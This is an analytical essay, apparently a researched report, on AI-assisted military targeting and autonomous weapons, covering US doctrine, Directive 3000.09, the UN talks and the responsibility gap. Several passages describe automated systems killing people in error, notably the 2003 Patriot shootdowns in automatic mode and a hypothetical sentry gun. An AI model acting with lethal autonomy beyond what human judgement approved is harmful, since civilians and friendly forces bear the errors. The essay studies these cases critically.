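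The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal and military criteria. The dispute is partly about what to call the software, but the disagreement about review is more important, because a 20-second check of someone's sex is not an independent examination. The army's rules could require a proper review even if officers under pressure didn't carry one out.

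### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026, about six weeks after the Minab strike, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The doctrine sets out official procedures for choosing what to attack. Bloomberg News reviewed the new version, which is unclassified but not public. The only public version dates from 2018.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning a human initiates actions. It envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If monitoring means the action goes ahead unless a person intervenes, this is the third degree of delegation. The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances may require completely autonomous systems.

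These passages are about the future and don't by themselves authorise such systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. How much human review this implies depends on which decisions count as critical. If approving the final list counts but ranking a thousand sites doesn't, the statement could be true even when people examine few of the sites closely.

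The document also warns the military against over-relying on AI without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law of war, and calls for clear ethical guidelines, though it doesn't provide them. An appendix cautions that automation is no replacement for human thinking. The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a process lasting several years. It is unclear whether they reflect anything learned in Iran.

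One proposed use of AI is to corroborate target data by quickly comparing it across several platforms. This would help if the platforms had observed the target independently. But if three databases list a building as a naval facility because two of them copied the third, their agreement adds no evidence. At Minab, comparing only databases with the old label would have made planners more confident in that label, but including the 2019 note or a current map could have exposed the error.

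### Whether faster targeting protects civilians

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, says that AI tools help leaders sift through vast amounts of data in seconds and make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Supporters could argue that this speed also protects civilians. Fast targeting lets a force attack a missile launcher before it fires at a town or moves next to an apartment block. Intelligence is also fresher when less time passes between seeing a target and attacking it. And if software takes over the sorting, analysts have more time to check for civilians.

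The first two benefits mostly concern moving targets. The school building had stood in the same place for years, so waiting another day to look at it would not have let it escape. Surprise can be a reason to strike many fixed sites at once, because a command centre that survives the first hour can direct a counterattack, and military planners reportedly wanted the first attack to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond. But the planners could still have checked the fixed sites months earlier, including the Minab site, which the database had listed for over a decade.

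The third benefit depends on whether commanders spend the time they save on more careful checks or on more targets. According to a White House count that Klare cites, US forces struck over 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, which is about 340 a day. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, worries that people will rely too much on the system and that approval "could end up just being a mere formality".

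Suppose 1% of the records in a target database are wrong. A staff that prepares 200 targets and catches 80% of the wrong records will approve an average of 0.4 wrong targets. With faster software, the same staff prepares 1,000 targets but has less time to check each one, so it catches only half of the wrong records and approves an average of five wrong targets. To get back to 0.4, it would have to catch 96% of the wrong records despite having less time for each check. The figures are invented, but the calculation shows why faster work can lead to more mistaken strikes even if the software makes no errors of its own.

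Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help fix such errors, for example by automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. This is the best argument for speed, because it speeds up the checking of targets. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the sort of evidence that such a search could have found at Minab.

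If a map check on 1,000 targets flagged 100, and four of those were really schools or clinics, analysts would have 96 false alarms to clear. At 20 minutes each, reviewing the flagged targets would take about 33 hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole list. But if another school was missing from the map, reviewers who treated the lack of a flag as clearance, much as some CENTCOM staff reportedly did with Maven, would leave it on the target list. An enemy could also label a barracks as a school online, so a flag should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal from the list.

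A stricter safeguard would block approval of any fixed target with an out-of-date record until someone had checked the record against a recent image. If CNN's sources are right about the ignored warnings, this rule might well have kept the Minab school off the target list. Unless planners had updated the records before the war, they would also have had to make the first wave smaller or delay it.

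## Weapons that select and attack targets on their own

At Minab, a person approved the target list, and anyone who had looked at a recent picture of the school could still have removed it from the list. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks a target without further human approval once someone activates it, so people have to make their checks before they know what the target will be.

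### From activation to impact

Before launching a hypothetical loitering munition, the crew loads a target profile, which describes what to attack. The profile may be the signal of a particular radar, the heat pattern of a tank's engine or a classifier trained on pictures of rocket launchers. The crew also sets a search area, a time limit and a threshold. When the munition reaches the area, its software scores every object the sensors detect against the profile. If several objects score above the threshold, the software ranks them and steers the munition toward the top one. If none does before the battery runs low, the munition may fly home, land or destroy itself.

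The crew chooses a description of the target, and events after launch determine which object fits it. For example, a munition that homes in on radar signals will attack whichever matching radar somebody switches on while the munition is in range. The crew may not know which radar that will be, or when or where it will transmit.

Suppose the munition searches a square 10 kilometres on each side, flies at 100 kilometres an hour and can examine a strip 500 metres wide. A full search takes two hours. In that time, a lorry on an ordinary road can travel 100 kilometres, so the munition may hit a vehicle that was far outside the area at launch. If the crew limits the search to 8 square kilometres, it takes about ten minutes, and the lorry can travel only about 8 kilometres. Tight limits on area and time therefore make the result much easier to foresee, but they also make the munition more likely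 to find nothing.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq involved the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Its computer classifies objects on the radar largely by how they fly. In semi-automatic mode, the crew has to order each shot, but in automatic mode the system fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless the crew stops it.

On 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, apparently coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

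A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry reported in 2004 that there were several causes. The Tornado met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which covered models from all over the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. The aircraft's transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a poor link to units that might have identified the aircraft. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

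On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado accident, crews had orders to keep their launchers on standby. When a false track that looked like a ballistic missile appeared, an officer told the battery to ready its launchers. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

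A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating routine was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This might suit a massive missile attack, but in Iraq the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks. Patriots shot down only one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties, but two of the eleven objects they engaged, or 18%, were friendly. As with police cameras, the base rate matters, because even a low error rate can make up a large share of engagements when friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles.

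The board recommended more operator involvement and control. That could have saved White, because nobody had decided to shoot at his aircraft. It might not have saved the Tornado's crew, since the Patriot operators did decide to fire. They needed better information about the object on their screen, or more time.

### What is documented in current wars

It is hard to establish whether a weapon used in a recent war chose its own target. A wrecked drone looks much the same whether a person or its software picked the target, and the side that launched it has reasons to exaggerate or deny the drone's abilities.

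The most famous case is from Libya. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described forces allied with the government using the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. According to Just Security, the drones attacked without a data link to their operator, which led some analysts to call them fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the whole strike. The missing data link doesn't prove the drones were fully autonomous, because an operator could have picked the target before the link was lost.

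In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. If a drone then lost its signal, its software could adjust the flight path, recognise and rank targets, and detonate on impact. Because people had picked the groups, the drones fit the US category of semi-autonomous weapons fairly well. The Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence says has been in use since February 2025, is a better candidate for full autonomy, but the claim comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

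Press accounts also differ on how autonomous the weapons in use generally are. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that compares coverage of the UN talks, cites Reuters on the use of semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and the US public radio network NPR on AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza that humans still control remotely. Both descriptions can be true of most weapons even if there are a few exceptions. Drone casualty figures don't show how often weapons select their own targets, because they include casualties from drones with human pilots. One estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* attributes about 70% of Russian casualties to drones, without indicating how many of those drones chose their own targets.

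The United States does not appear to have fielded an offensive weapon of this kind. Just Security found no reports that it has, but also no direct statement from the Pentagon that it hasn't.

### Whether machines could discriminate better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons could eventually protect civilians better than soldiers do.

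1. Soldiers harm civilians partly because they are afraid, angry, exhausted or vengeful.
2. A machine has no such feelings, and it can wait for better evidence even if waiting gets it destroyed.
3. A machine can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.
4. So a well-designed machine could make fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers.
5. If it does, armed forces ought to use it.

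Good evidence supports the claim about soldiers. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or their property. But feelings also restrain people. A soldier may see that a man holding a rifle is terrified and about to drop it, and pity may stop her from shooting him even though the rules allow her to kill him.

A machine can hold fire at its own risk, but only if its owner configures it to. A commander who loses expensive drones because they hold fire may lower the threshold for firing. Machines can also make mistakes that have nothing to do with fear. The Patriot's computer misidentified the Tornado because its criteria were too broad.

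More sensor data helps with some tasks more than others. A tank has a distinctive shape, and a warship's radar has a distinctive signal. But a fighter who is wounded or trying to surrender may look almost exactly like one who is about to shoot, though the law protects only the first. The Red Cross worries that autonomous weapons can't tell them apart. Arkin could reply that a weapon might attack only tanks and radars, which are easier to identify. That is sensible, but such a weapon wouldn't replace frightened soldiers where they do the most harm, such as at checkpoints and in house searches.

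Arkin compares the machine with a soldier in danger, but many of the soldiers it would replace are drone pilots who, like the machine, do not risk their lives. Software can already help these pilots recognise objects, so the fair comparison is between a machine alone and a remote pilot with the same software. The machine might still perform better, particularly against tired pilots, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison from combat.

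Even if machines passed that test on average, their errors could be more concentrated, because a fault in a shared classifier could affect every drone that uses it on the same day, while one soldier's bad decision affects one patrol. Arkin doesn't claim that today's machines are good enough, and he has supported a moratorium until they are. His disagreement with campaigners is therefore smaller than it first appears.

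### The argument from unpredictability

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, argues that people who plan attacks can't make the judgements the law requires if they can't foresee what an autonomous weapon will do. They have to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. To do so, they need a reasonable idea of what the weapon will hit and who will be nearby, which for an autonomous weapon depends on what its sensors detect after launch.

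Suppose a district contains 20 rocket launchers and 200 civilian lorries, and a munition's software scores 90% of launchers and 2% of lorries above its threshold. If the munition attacks one of the resulting 18 launchers and 4 lorries at random, it has an 82% chance of hitting a launcher. Now suppose 18 of the 20 launchers drive away before it arrives. On average, 1.8 launchers and 4 lorries remain above the threshold, so the chance of hitting a launcher falls to 31%. The software still performs as it did in tests, but the officer who approved the mission was relying on the 82% figure.

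The law asks for reasonable judgements on the information available, not exact foresight. An artillery crew can't know who will walk into a field while the shell is in the air, but the shell lands within a minute or so, near a place the crew chose. An officer can make a similar judgement about an autonomous weapon that briefly searches a small area. The comparison fails for a munition that roams for hours.

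Another objection is that autonomous weapons vary greatly in how predictable they are. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects approaching over open sea selects targets by itself but is quite predictable. This is correct, and the Red Cross's proposal allows for it. Anews reports that the organisation wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans, but only to restrict the rest. The unpredictability argument supports the first ban and the restrictions, but the ban on targeting people needs a further reason, such as the difficulty of recognising surrender or the belief that software should never decide to kill a person. Georgia Hinds, a Red Cross legal adviser, calls the latter "a fundamental ethical concern".

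Testing can reduce the uncertainty, but the rule of three implies that this takes very many trials without a failure. An enemy will also try to create conditions that none of the trials covered.

### The argument from speed and jamming

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that human approval takes too long, or that the enemy will block the radio link it depends on.

| Premise | Objection |
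|---|---|
| Some threats arrive faster than a person can decide | True of missiles approaching a ship, but most buildings and parked vehicles can wait |
| Jamming cuts the link to the operator | An operator can pick the target before the link fails, or steer the drone through a fibre-optic cable |
| A force that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't | Sometimes, but a fast mistake can also kill that force's own people |
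| So armed forces need weapons that select and attack alone | This follows only for tasks where the other premises hold |

The argument for letting weapons select and attack targets on their own is strongest for missile defence, where many navies have accepted it for decades. It is harder to judge when jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. A cable can replace that link but limits the drone's range, and a target picked in advance may move. If a force can't reach an enemy rocket launcher in a jammed area, the rockets may kill its people, so refusing to use an autonomous drone can also lead to deaths.

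The premise about losing to a faster enemy is partly self-fulfilling. If each side removes human approval because it expects the other to do so, both end up with less control than they wanted and neither gains an advantage. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026, described in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, already cites adversaries' advances in AI as a reason for more autonomy. An agreement between rivals could ease the pressure, but each would need a way to check what the other's software does, which an update can change overnight.

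### Three standards and one attack

Most governments agree that people should keep some control over these weapons, but they describe it in different words. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at the UN in September 2025. The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". UN drafts have used "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

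Suppose an officer expects enemy rocket launchers to enter a district of 100 square kilometres, where jamming blocks all radio signals. She wants to send a munition to search the district for six hours and attack any launcher it finds. That morning's pictures show few civilians, but a main road crosses the district.

| Standard | What it would forbid here |
|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | The six-hour search, because she can't foresee who will be on the road. It might permit ten minutes over a small, closed area |
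| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Launching without thinking about the road, or with a weapon that hasn't passed the required reviews. It would not clearly forbid the search |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The search, if she can't understand the weapon's likely effects around traffic. It might permit the same search over open sea |

These readings are reasonable but not official. Some supporters of meaningful human control would also require that a person be able to call off the attack, which would forbid every version of the mission in which the weapon is beyond radio contact. The American phrase gives a commander the most freedom over when to exercise her judgement. The UN phrase covers both her judgement and her control, but "context-appropriate" leaves much to the discretion of whoever assesses the context.

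Readers can also infer less about a country from its wording than they might expect. The Cove notes that British defence policy uses both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control", the latter "through context-appropriate human involvement". NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A rule setting maximum search areas and times for particular surroundings would settle the officer's case much more clearly than any of these phrases.

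### What the US directive requires

Directive 3000.09 sets out what the US military must do before using autonomous weapons, but doesn't ban them. Some American officers nevertheless believe that their country forbids weapons without a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes an Army colonel who said so in 2021 and corrects him.

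Developers have to test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. According to a 2012 description by the Federation of American Scientists, the directive's original purpose was to reduce "unintended engagements" with causes such as coding errors, cyberattacks and misunderstandings between people and machines, a description that would fit the Patriot accidents.

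Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment, as Army Recognition explains. Some are exempt, including certain supervised weapons that defend ships and bases. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

Outsiders can't easily check how well the reviews work. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since asked for somewhat more information. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists an enacted section, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, that it describes as covering legal reviews and notification of waivers from the directive.

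The Pentagon's wider oversight of military AI is short of staff, and the military seems to be adding AI faster than people to oversee it. Congress's auditors found that the office for responsible AI had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished in April. A council that was supposed to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In the same audit, four of ten project officials said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, KJZZ reports. The office does not run the directive's weapon reviews, so these figures don't show that those reviews are failing.

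### A missed deadline, a draft law and a new command

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No revised directive appeared to be public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it.

The memorandum gives few clues about what will change. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These goals can conflict, since realistic tests take time. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned against shortening tests or weakening human judgement and asked what protects civilians in countries that host US forces (Gallego, 2026). The memorandum also orders a yearly review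 of the directive, its first fixed revision cycle according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Frequent revision could keep the rules up to date with the technology, or give every administration an easy opportunity to loosen them.

Congress could make some of the rules harder to loosen by putting them into law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft requires that human operators be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its operation. It also requires systems to record the data and logic behind their choice of target, and it calls for a central repository of failures and near misses. The draft forbids autonomous systems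 and AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but it doesn't forbid AI that helps choose nuclear targets.

The supervision requirement could be stricter than the directive. A munition that searches for targets beyond radio contact can't receive an order to stop. Perhaps a timer that ends the mission would count as a method of termination, but a court or a Pentagon lawyer would have to decide. The repository could be just as valuable, because investigators at Minab and after the Patriot accidents had to reconstruct what the software had shown to whom. Testing may be the weak point, since the draft assigns it to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The bill was still open on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to strengthen it.

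Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, to be led by a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to name a commander to the president by 7 January. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing authority if Congress doesn't pass a law. The command's mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly. Many of these may have human pilots, so it is unclear from the command's name how many will choose their own targets.

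### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, mainly over whether the military could use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, but accepted that such weapons might become necessary for national defence. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose. It said it had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. When the two sides failed to agree, the government barred the company.

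The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system or prevent its use in a mission, and must normally end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. The government's worry is understandable, because soldiers could die if a supplier that disapproved of an operation switched off a system during a battle. The government is also accountable to voters, who cannot remove a company's board.

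None of this addresses Amodei's claim about whether the model is reliable enough. That is a question of evidence, and nobody has published tests of a language model choosing targets under combat conditions. If the Pentagon had no plans for such use, accepting the limit would have made little practical difference in the short term. The Pentagon could reply that a contract's wording might cause trouble later, for instance if the two sides disagreed about whether a supervised missile defence counted as fully autonomous. A limit set by law or by the directive would apply to every supplier and avoid having private companies make military policy.

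### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for 13 years. On 4 September 2026, the Convention's expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument. The group's Chair, In den Bosch, summarised them at a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript. The elements characterise the weapons and affirm that the law of armed conflict applies to them. They require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with that law. They also include measures on responsibility and measures to reduce risk. The risk measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

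These elements are not binding, and several delegations were unhappy about what the group had left out. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France said the omissions included legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on how far a system may change the parameters of its own mission. The lack of such limits is a serious gap, since an officer who approves a ten-minute search needs to know that the software can't extend it. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

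The review conference then had to decide what to do with the elements. It opened in Geneva on 16 November.

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, New Zealand and four others | Negotiations on a binding treaty |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, possibly with some non-binding parts |
| France | In September, a mandate that could be for negotiation, or whatever could win consensus |
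| India | More time for discussion, without stigmatising the technology |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone |
| United States | Five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument |
| Russia | Further discussion, but no new restrictions |
| Human Rights Watch and other campaigners | One year to negotiate a binding protocol |

NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) describes seven countries' proposal for negotiations, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) gives the campaigners' timetable. Banner and Backbone cites Newsweek for the American proposal.

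Russia argued in September that existing law covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm to civilians, and that states should decide for themselves how to control them. The United States also thought more work was needed on how existing law applies. Supporters of a treaty replied that more than ten years of discussion had been enough. Ukraine, which has strong reason to want effective drones, was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, according to *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua based on the Guardian's coverage.

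The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November and gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The chair had earlier proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol, but treaty supporters did not get that commitment. The group is to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028.

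The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules, but diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the Americans were looking for a text that everyone could accept. The Guardian listed France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but NPR listed them among at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. France's September statement may explain part of this discrepancy, since France was open to negotiations but willing to settle for less.

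Under the convention, a single country can block a decision. The UN General Assembly can act by majority, and in one of its committees in October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations, Anews reports. Campaigners have suggested moving the talks to the Assembly. South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the discussion between forums. A treaty that the main military powers ignored would leave many of the most advanced weapons unregulated, but it could still affect what other countries buy and what those powers' allies are willing to do alongside them. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines took their effort outside the convention for similar reasons in the 1990s and agreed their own treaty in 1997. Most of the world has joined it, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

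## Whether anyone is responsible for a machine's error

Governments want people to keep control of weapons partly so that somebody answers for a wrongful attack. Some philosophers argue that when an error in a machine's software causes such an attack, it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible.

Suppose an army installs an automatic gun on the fence around an ammunition depot. The gun fires at anyone who carries a weapon into a closed strip of ground. In tests, people carrying rakes, hoes and other harmless objects approached it 30,000 times, and it never fired. The colonel in charge read the test report and put up warning signs. One evening, a farmer takes a shortcut across the strip with a long-handled pruning saw on his shoulder. The software classifies the saw as a rifle, and the gun kills him. The developers, the testers and the colonel all seem to have done their jobs carefully,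 so it isn't obvious whom his family should blame.

### Four meanings of accountability

Someone who asks who is accountable for the farmer's death may want to know who caused it, who deserves blame for it, who owes the family an explanation, or who owes them compensation. These can be different people. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck, despite driving carefully. He caused the death but doesn't deserve blame for it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), argues that the driver still owes the parents an explanation, and that they could rightly resent him if he dismissed the accident as nothing to do with him. The compensation may come from an insurer that had no part in the accident.

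Even a landslide can cause harm, but blaming someone for harm implies that they acted wrongly and have no good excuse.

An explanation in this sense requires the person to give their own reasons for acting as they did and to show that they took the danger to others seriously. A technical account of what went wrong, which any engineer could give, is not enough. The colonel would have to tell the family why he thought the depot needed the gun and what he knew about its errors. A defence ministry could compensate the family without telling them any of this.

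### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a learning machine causes harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their shared argument has four steps.

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they could control and foresee it.
2. When a learning machine makes an error, no designer, commander or operator could control or foresee that particular error.
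3. The machine can't deserve blame either.
4. So nobody deserves blame for the error.

Sparrow adds that killing in war is permissible only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He concludes that armies should not use such machines.

Matthias supports the second step by comparing learning machines with ordinary ones. The maker of an ordinary machine determines how it behaves, but if a machine keeps learning from what it encounters, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close.

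Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would take too many resources. He argues that blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. He thinks punishing the commander would also be unfair if the robot chose its own targets, because the commander's orders did not determine its choice. He compares such robots to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to be blamed.

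The sentry gun is a much simpler machine than this. Its developers froze its settings before the tests, so the same picture always produces the same score. Nobody could predict the farmer's death because nobody knew what the camera would see that evening, not because the gun had developed aims of its own. Sparrow accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon may be like firing long-range artillery, where a shell can land in the wrong place and the officer remains responsible for the decision to fire. By Sparrow's reasoning, the colonel is responsible for the decision to switch on the gun.

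### Control over the risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that commanders have enough of it. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if, across all relevantly similar situations, it would happen whenever they gave a certain order and never when they didn't. By this test, the colonel controlled whether the fence had a gun that might kill somebody, so he is responsible for taking that risk. He did not control whether this farmer died, since the same order on another evening would have killed nobody.

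Other philosophers reject the first step of the argument because they don't think responsibility requires control over the harm itself. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but people still blame him because he could have chosen not to drink. On this view, the colonel could be responsible for the death, not only for the risk.

Himmelreich supports his own view with the example of a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer can't control which of them dies, but this is clearly no excuse. The example is not very close to the colonel's case, because the killer knows that someone will die and wants it to happen. His example of a mountain rescue is a better comparison. A rescue leader sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader has to answer for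 the decision, but whether they deserve blame depends on the evidence they had and how carefully they weighed it.

The second step of the argument also concerns foresight. Himmelreich replies that any commander knows a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, and that armies test weapons to find out how often. The sentry gun's test report contains more of a warning than it seems to. By the rule of three, 30,000 clean trials rule out only failure rates above 1 in 10,000, even if all the trials were independent. If ten farm workers a day cross the strip with their tools, that makes 3,650 crossings a year. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one wrongful killing in a year would be

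1 − 0.9999^3,650 ≈ 31%

If only one person a month crosses the strip, the chance is about 0.1%. The true failure rate may be much lower, but the tests don't establish that. So installing the gun could be reasonable at a remote depot but reckless beside a busy farm, even with the same test report. The colonel also chose where to put the gun, so full testing isn't enough to clear him of blame.

If the depot is remote and the risk was reasonable, a defender of the responsibility gap can reply that the colonel doesn't deserve blame for taking it, so there is still nobody to blame for the death. This seems right. The colonel controlled whether to deploy the gun, but a careful commander and a reckless one would both have that control. Himmelreich says that control is at most part of what makes someone responsible, and he mostly defends the claim that commanders must answer for their decisions.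 Having to answer for a decision is less than being blamed for it, though it may be what a grieving family most wants.

The argument for a responsibility gap is weaker when commanders know very little about how a weapon will behave. Their ignorance is no excuse, because deploying a lethal weapon without knowing how often it errs is reckless. Sparrow could answer that recklessness is a lesser wrong than deliberately bombing prisoners, so the blame would still be too small for the crime. But this reply applies only if the machine can commit a deliberate crime, and a classifier that misidentifies a target can't do that.

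### Blaming the machine

Sparrow argues that a machine can deserve blame only if we can punish it, and that punishment has to make it suffer. The suffering would have to be real enough that people who punished the wrong robot would feel they had done it a serious injustice. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives.

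Some philosophers are more open to machine responsibility. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the objection that nobody would be a suitable subject of punishment. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* mentions a proposal by Christian List to treat some AI systems like companies, which can bear a form of responsibility as groups. These ideas may have merit for future machines, but they don't help with the sentry gun, because even crushing it in front of the family would only destroy equipment.

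Robillard takes the opposite view in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), concluding that there are "no killer robots, just us". If he is right, autonomous weapons are not agents, so people can't shift the blame onto them. But everyone involved may have acted reasonably, so it doesn't follow that any person deserves blame.

### When everyone was careful

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that such a death leaves no responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, if the harm leads back to responsible people, existing practices of blame and excuse can deal with them. If it doesn't, and the machine isn't a suitable target of blame, then demanding a culprit is a mistake, so no responsibility is missing.

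The second half of this argument is too hasty. People designed the gun, loaded it and pointed it at the strip, so its errors are unlike a lightning strike, for which nobody demands a culprit. It is reasonable to ask whether replacing a human sentry with the gun has removed someone who would have been responsible. Under Himmelreich's definition, a responsibility gap exists only if a person who did the same thing as the machine would have been responsible for it.

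If a careful sentry would also have mistaken the farmer's saw for a rifle in the evening light, he would have had a good excuse, so no one would have been to blame even without the automated gun. But suppose any sentry would have recognised the farmer, who walks past every week. A sentry who shot him would then have committed a serious wrong, but if the gun shoots him, there may be no one to blame, which is a real gap in responsibility. Still, a sentry who recognised the farmer would almost certainly not have fired, so the gun's failure to recognise him matters more to his family than the lack of someone to blame.

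Simpson and Müller (2016) accept that there can be cases where nobody is to blame for a machine's error, but don't think such cases are new or always a problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this if it has kept the risk low, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that engineers and courts have settled what precautions are reasonable for bridges, but nobody has yet done so for AI. They also object to leaving that decision to engineers. Courts in English-speaking countries once relied heavily on doctors' opinions to decide whether another doctor had been negligent, but have become less willing to do so, partly because a profession's standards may serve its own members.

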